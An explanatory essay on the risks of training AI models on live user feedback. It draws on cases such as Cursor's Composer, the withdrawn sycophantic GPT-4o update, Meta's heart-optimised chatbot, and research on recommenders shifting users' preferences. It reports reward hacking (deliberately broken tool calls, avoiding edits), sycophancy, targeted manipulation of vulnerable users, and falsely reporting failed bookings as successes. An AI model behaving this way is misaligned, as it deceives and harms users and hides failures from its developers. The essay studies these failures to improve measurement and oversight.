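| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three are improvements, but Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Cursor's reward also depends on the model's edits and users' responses, so the first two figures may have improved partly because the model was trained to increase that reward.

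### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose a success scores +1, a failure scores −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success. An attempt averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. Cursor discards examples with broken calls, so a broken call is never penalized. If the algorithm trains on these scores directly, it makes attempts less likely. The probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1, so broken calls can become more likely even though the model never trains on one. These scores create an incentive for broken calls on any task with less than a 50% chance of success.

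Cursor corrected this by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, an attempt that scores −0.6 is the better choice. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they found the problem.

In the other failure, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave Composer no incentive to stop asking them, so the editing rate would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

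The share of edits that users keep could have hidden this failure. Suppose users keep 90% of the edits on 80 easy tasks and 40% of the edits on 20 hard ones. If Composer attempts every task, users keep 80 of 100 edits. If it asks questions on the hard tasks instead of editing, they keep 72 of 80, so the share rises from 80% to 90% even though users get less done.

Jackson and colleagues argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition. They treat each exploit as a bug report. But both failures occurred because the reward did not capture what users wanted, and an exploit only helps as a bug report if someone notices it.

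### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

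A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the ratings contain useful information. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the ratings and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown. Its later account of the goblins also lacks a comparable test.

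The update had passed several checks before release.

| Check | Result | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good | None of the release tests tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the model | It relied on ratings, preferences and usage |
| Expert testers | Some said the model felt slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the other results |

The A/B test had a comparison group but measured success in much the same way as the reward. If agreeable answers earn more thumbs-up ratings during training, they will probably earn more in the test too.

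OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of completing the release, while monitoring usage and user feedback. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day. User feedback had helped cause the problem and then helped expose it. Staff interpreted the later feedback, whereas the training algorithm had only made highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI has since said that concerns about behaviour can block a release even when the A/B results look good.

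Cursor's and OpenAI's experiences suggest that the effect of live feedback depends on how well the reward captures users' interests, how late any harm appears, whether dissatisfied users stay in the data, and whether the company keeps a comparison group outside the loop.

### When the reward captures only part of users' interests

In a live test, Meta measured the downsides of training on a narrow signal. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react with a heart to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

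| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from offline tests with a reward model trained on experts' judgements. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often because people often give a heart at the end of a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye in every reply. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

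Users originally gave hearts to about one reply in 1,000, so the 28% increase means about 280 more hearts per million replies. Replies containing "bye" increased by about 20,800 per million.

The reward model had looked excellent beforehand, when its average score across ten chatbot versions had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts. But Meta had not trained those versions directly to earn hearts. A measure that predicts users' reactions well can stop doing so once a model is trained to score highly on it.

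In the CharacterFlywheel project, Nie and colleagues relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators and used predictions of user behaviour only to select training examples. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. With the other version, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. A reward model trained on user conversations scored that version's answers higher 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. The team now treats a large gap between the two reward models, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning of overfitting.

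Engagement may rise even when users would be better off with a different answer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai that could disempower users in ways they might regret. It found that real users gave a thumbs-up more often than the baseline to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Some people may want to defer to an assistant, so a high rating doesn't prove manipulation, but it is only weak evidence that the answer was good for the user.

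Averages can also hide harm to a small group. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users. In a therapy setting, only 2% of the users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving the others appropriate advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored no worse than before training.

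Removing bad examples did not reliably solve the problem. In a booking task, the assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant learned to steer users away from booking. Williams and colleagues also tried using the flagged conversations as negative examples, but no version of the filter worked best in every case. Cursor fixed its broken tool calls by using them as negative examples, but software can recognise an invalid tool call every time, whereas a filter can easily miss subtle manipulation. These experiments show what such rewards can teach, but they don't measure how often real users would give them.

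### When harm appears after the reward

Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If the edit contains a bug that doesn't cause trouble until six months later, users may keep the edit, and training will treat it as a success.

Waiting for later evidence conflicts with keeping data on-policy. If Cursor released a version every five hours, feedback that took a week to arrive would be about a model more than 30 versions old. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent as Composer takes on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will judge a finished result.

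*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the withdrawn update, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That is difficult because long-term outcomes have many causes. Han and colleagues warn that it is much harder to predict whether users will return than whether they will give a heart. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several kinds of user behaviour over several periods, so developers can see when training improves one at the expense of others.

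In recommenders, the delay can also cause a problem because the system may change the preferences that later determine its score. Suppose a user watches varied videos for 60 minutes a day. She would watch outrage videos for only 40 minutes a day at first, but after ten days she would come to like them and watch for 90. Over 30 days, the varied videos would get 1,800 minutes of viewing and the outrage videos 10 × 40 + 20 × 90 = 2,200. A system trained to maximise the monthly total would recommend the outrage videos, and by the end its data would show high engagement.

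In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this incentive in a simulation. They represented an item as a list of numbers x and a user's preferences as another list u, and calculated engagement as the dot product x · u. They scored each recommender's choices by the user's current preferences, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have developed with random recommendations.

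| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises all three scores over the long term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender achieved the highest engagement by moving users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Adding the other two scores to the reward greatly reduced this shift, with some loss of engagement. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built the simulation to reward changing users' preferences, so the results can't show how common the problem is.

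Not every change in preferences is harmful. A user may be glad that an app taught her to like jazz and sorry that it gave her a taste for gossip. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues on theoretical grounds that designers must learn which preferences people want to have. Clicks don't provide this information, because the user may click on jazz and gossip equally often.

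The field evidence is more limited. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence recommenders have on preferences in practice. They cite studies in which the content people saw affected their moods, beliefs and preferences, but content can have these effects without a recommender having learned to exploit them.

### When dissatisfied users leave

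User feedback is most useful when it explains what went wrong. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that shows the model a user's follow-up message, works out how the model would have answered with that information, and trains it on the difference between that answer and the original. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) cautions that one message may call for several changes that apply in different situations, or may give no reliable basis for a lasting change.

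Many dissatisfied users don't explain what went wrong. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied a small language model that shopped for simulated users and trained each night on attempts accepted by a judge, a separate model. The judge read the users' reactions but did not see whether the purchase was right. One user asked for loafers, and the model bought nothing. The user thanked it for trying and left, and the judge gave the attempt 100 out of 100.

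Three of five runs with this judge collapsed after the first night, when the model had learned from one to three polite goodbyes. Test scores in those runs fell to between 0 and 3 because the model had almost stopped buying anything. When trained on the true outcomes instead, the model scored 62 after two weeks.

Kongsilp then had the judge first decide whether a reaction was a clear verdict. Four of five runs scored 53–60 after two weeks but had fallen to 9–22 by day 60. The accepted attempts were still mostly real successes, but there were too few of them. In a separate customer-service test, users couldn't see whether the model had completed their request, and 80% of the accepted attempts were failures that users had thanked the model for. A better judge of reactions can't fix this, because the users don't know whether their request was completed.

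A few bad examples would probably not ruin a system that trains on billions of tokens, as Composer does. But more data won't remove a bias in who responds. Suppose 40 of 100 users are dissatisfied and 30 of them leave. The share of users who are satisfied rises from 60% to 86%, even though the product hasn't improved.

A company can avoid this error by counting everyone it originally assigned to a version. Meta's measure of engagement breadth does this by counting people who stop using the chatbot as zero. Its measure of engagement depth includes only people who used the chatbot during the test, so it could rise because less interested users left.

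### Keeping a comparison group outside the loop

Frequent releases make slow changes hard to see. Suppose each new version of Composer is 0.2% less useful than the last, which is too little for a test to detect. At one release every five hours, there would be 144 releases in 30 days, and usefulness would fall by about 25%. A company that compared each version only with its predecessor could miss the whole decline. It could detect the decline by keeping a random group of users on the starting version for the full 30 days. Cursor does not say whether it keeps such a group.

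A frozen version works as a comparison for a coding model over a month, but a frozen news recommender would go out of date within days. The recommender's comparison version has to keep learning, which causes an error if both versions train on the same data. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls this error symbiosis bias and confirms it with data from a large test on a global recommender.

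*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes how a new algorithm can affect the comparison group in a test. The new algorithm leads its users to engage more with recently published content, and the old algorithm then trains on their data, which changes what the comparison group sees. Harmful habits could spread in the same way, and the test would then underestimate the harm.

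The company can train each version only on its own users' data, but each version then has less data to learn from. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) instead keeps the pooled data and estimates how likely each data point was to come from each group. It uses these probabilities to weight the data, so that each version trains on data closer to what its own users would have produced.

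Separate training data still don't isolate the groups completely. If video makers respond to the new recommender by making more videos that provoke outrage, users of the old one will see those videos too. A company could reduce this effect by running the versions in different countries, but differences between the countries would make the results harder to interpret.

The comparison also needs at least one measure that training does not reward. For Composer, the editing rate exposed a fault that the share of kept edits could have hidden. For a chatbot, experts could read a random sample of conversations from each group without knowing which version the users had talked to, and the company could ask users a month later whether they regretted following the chatbot's advice.
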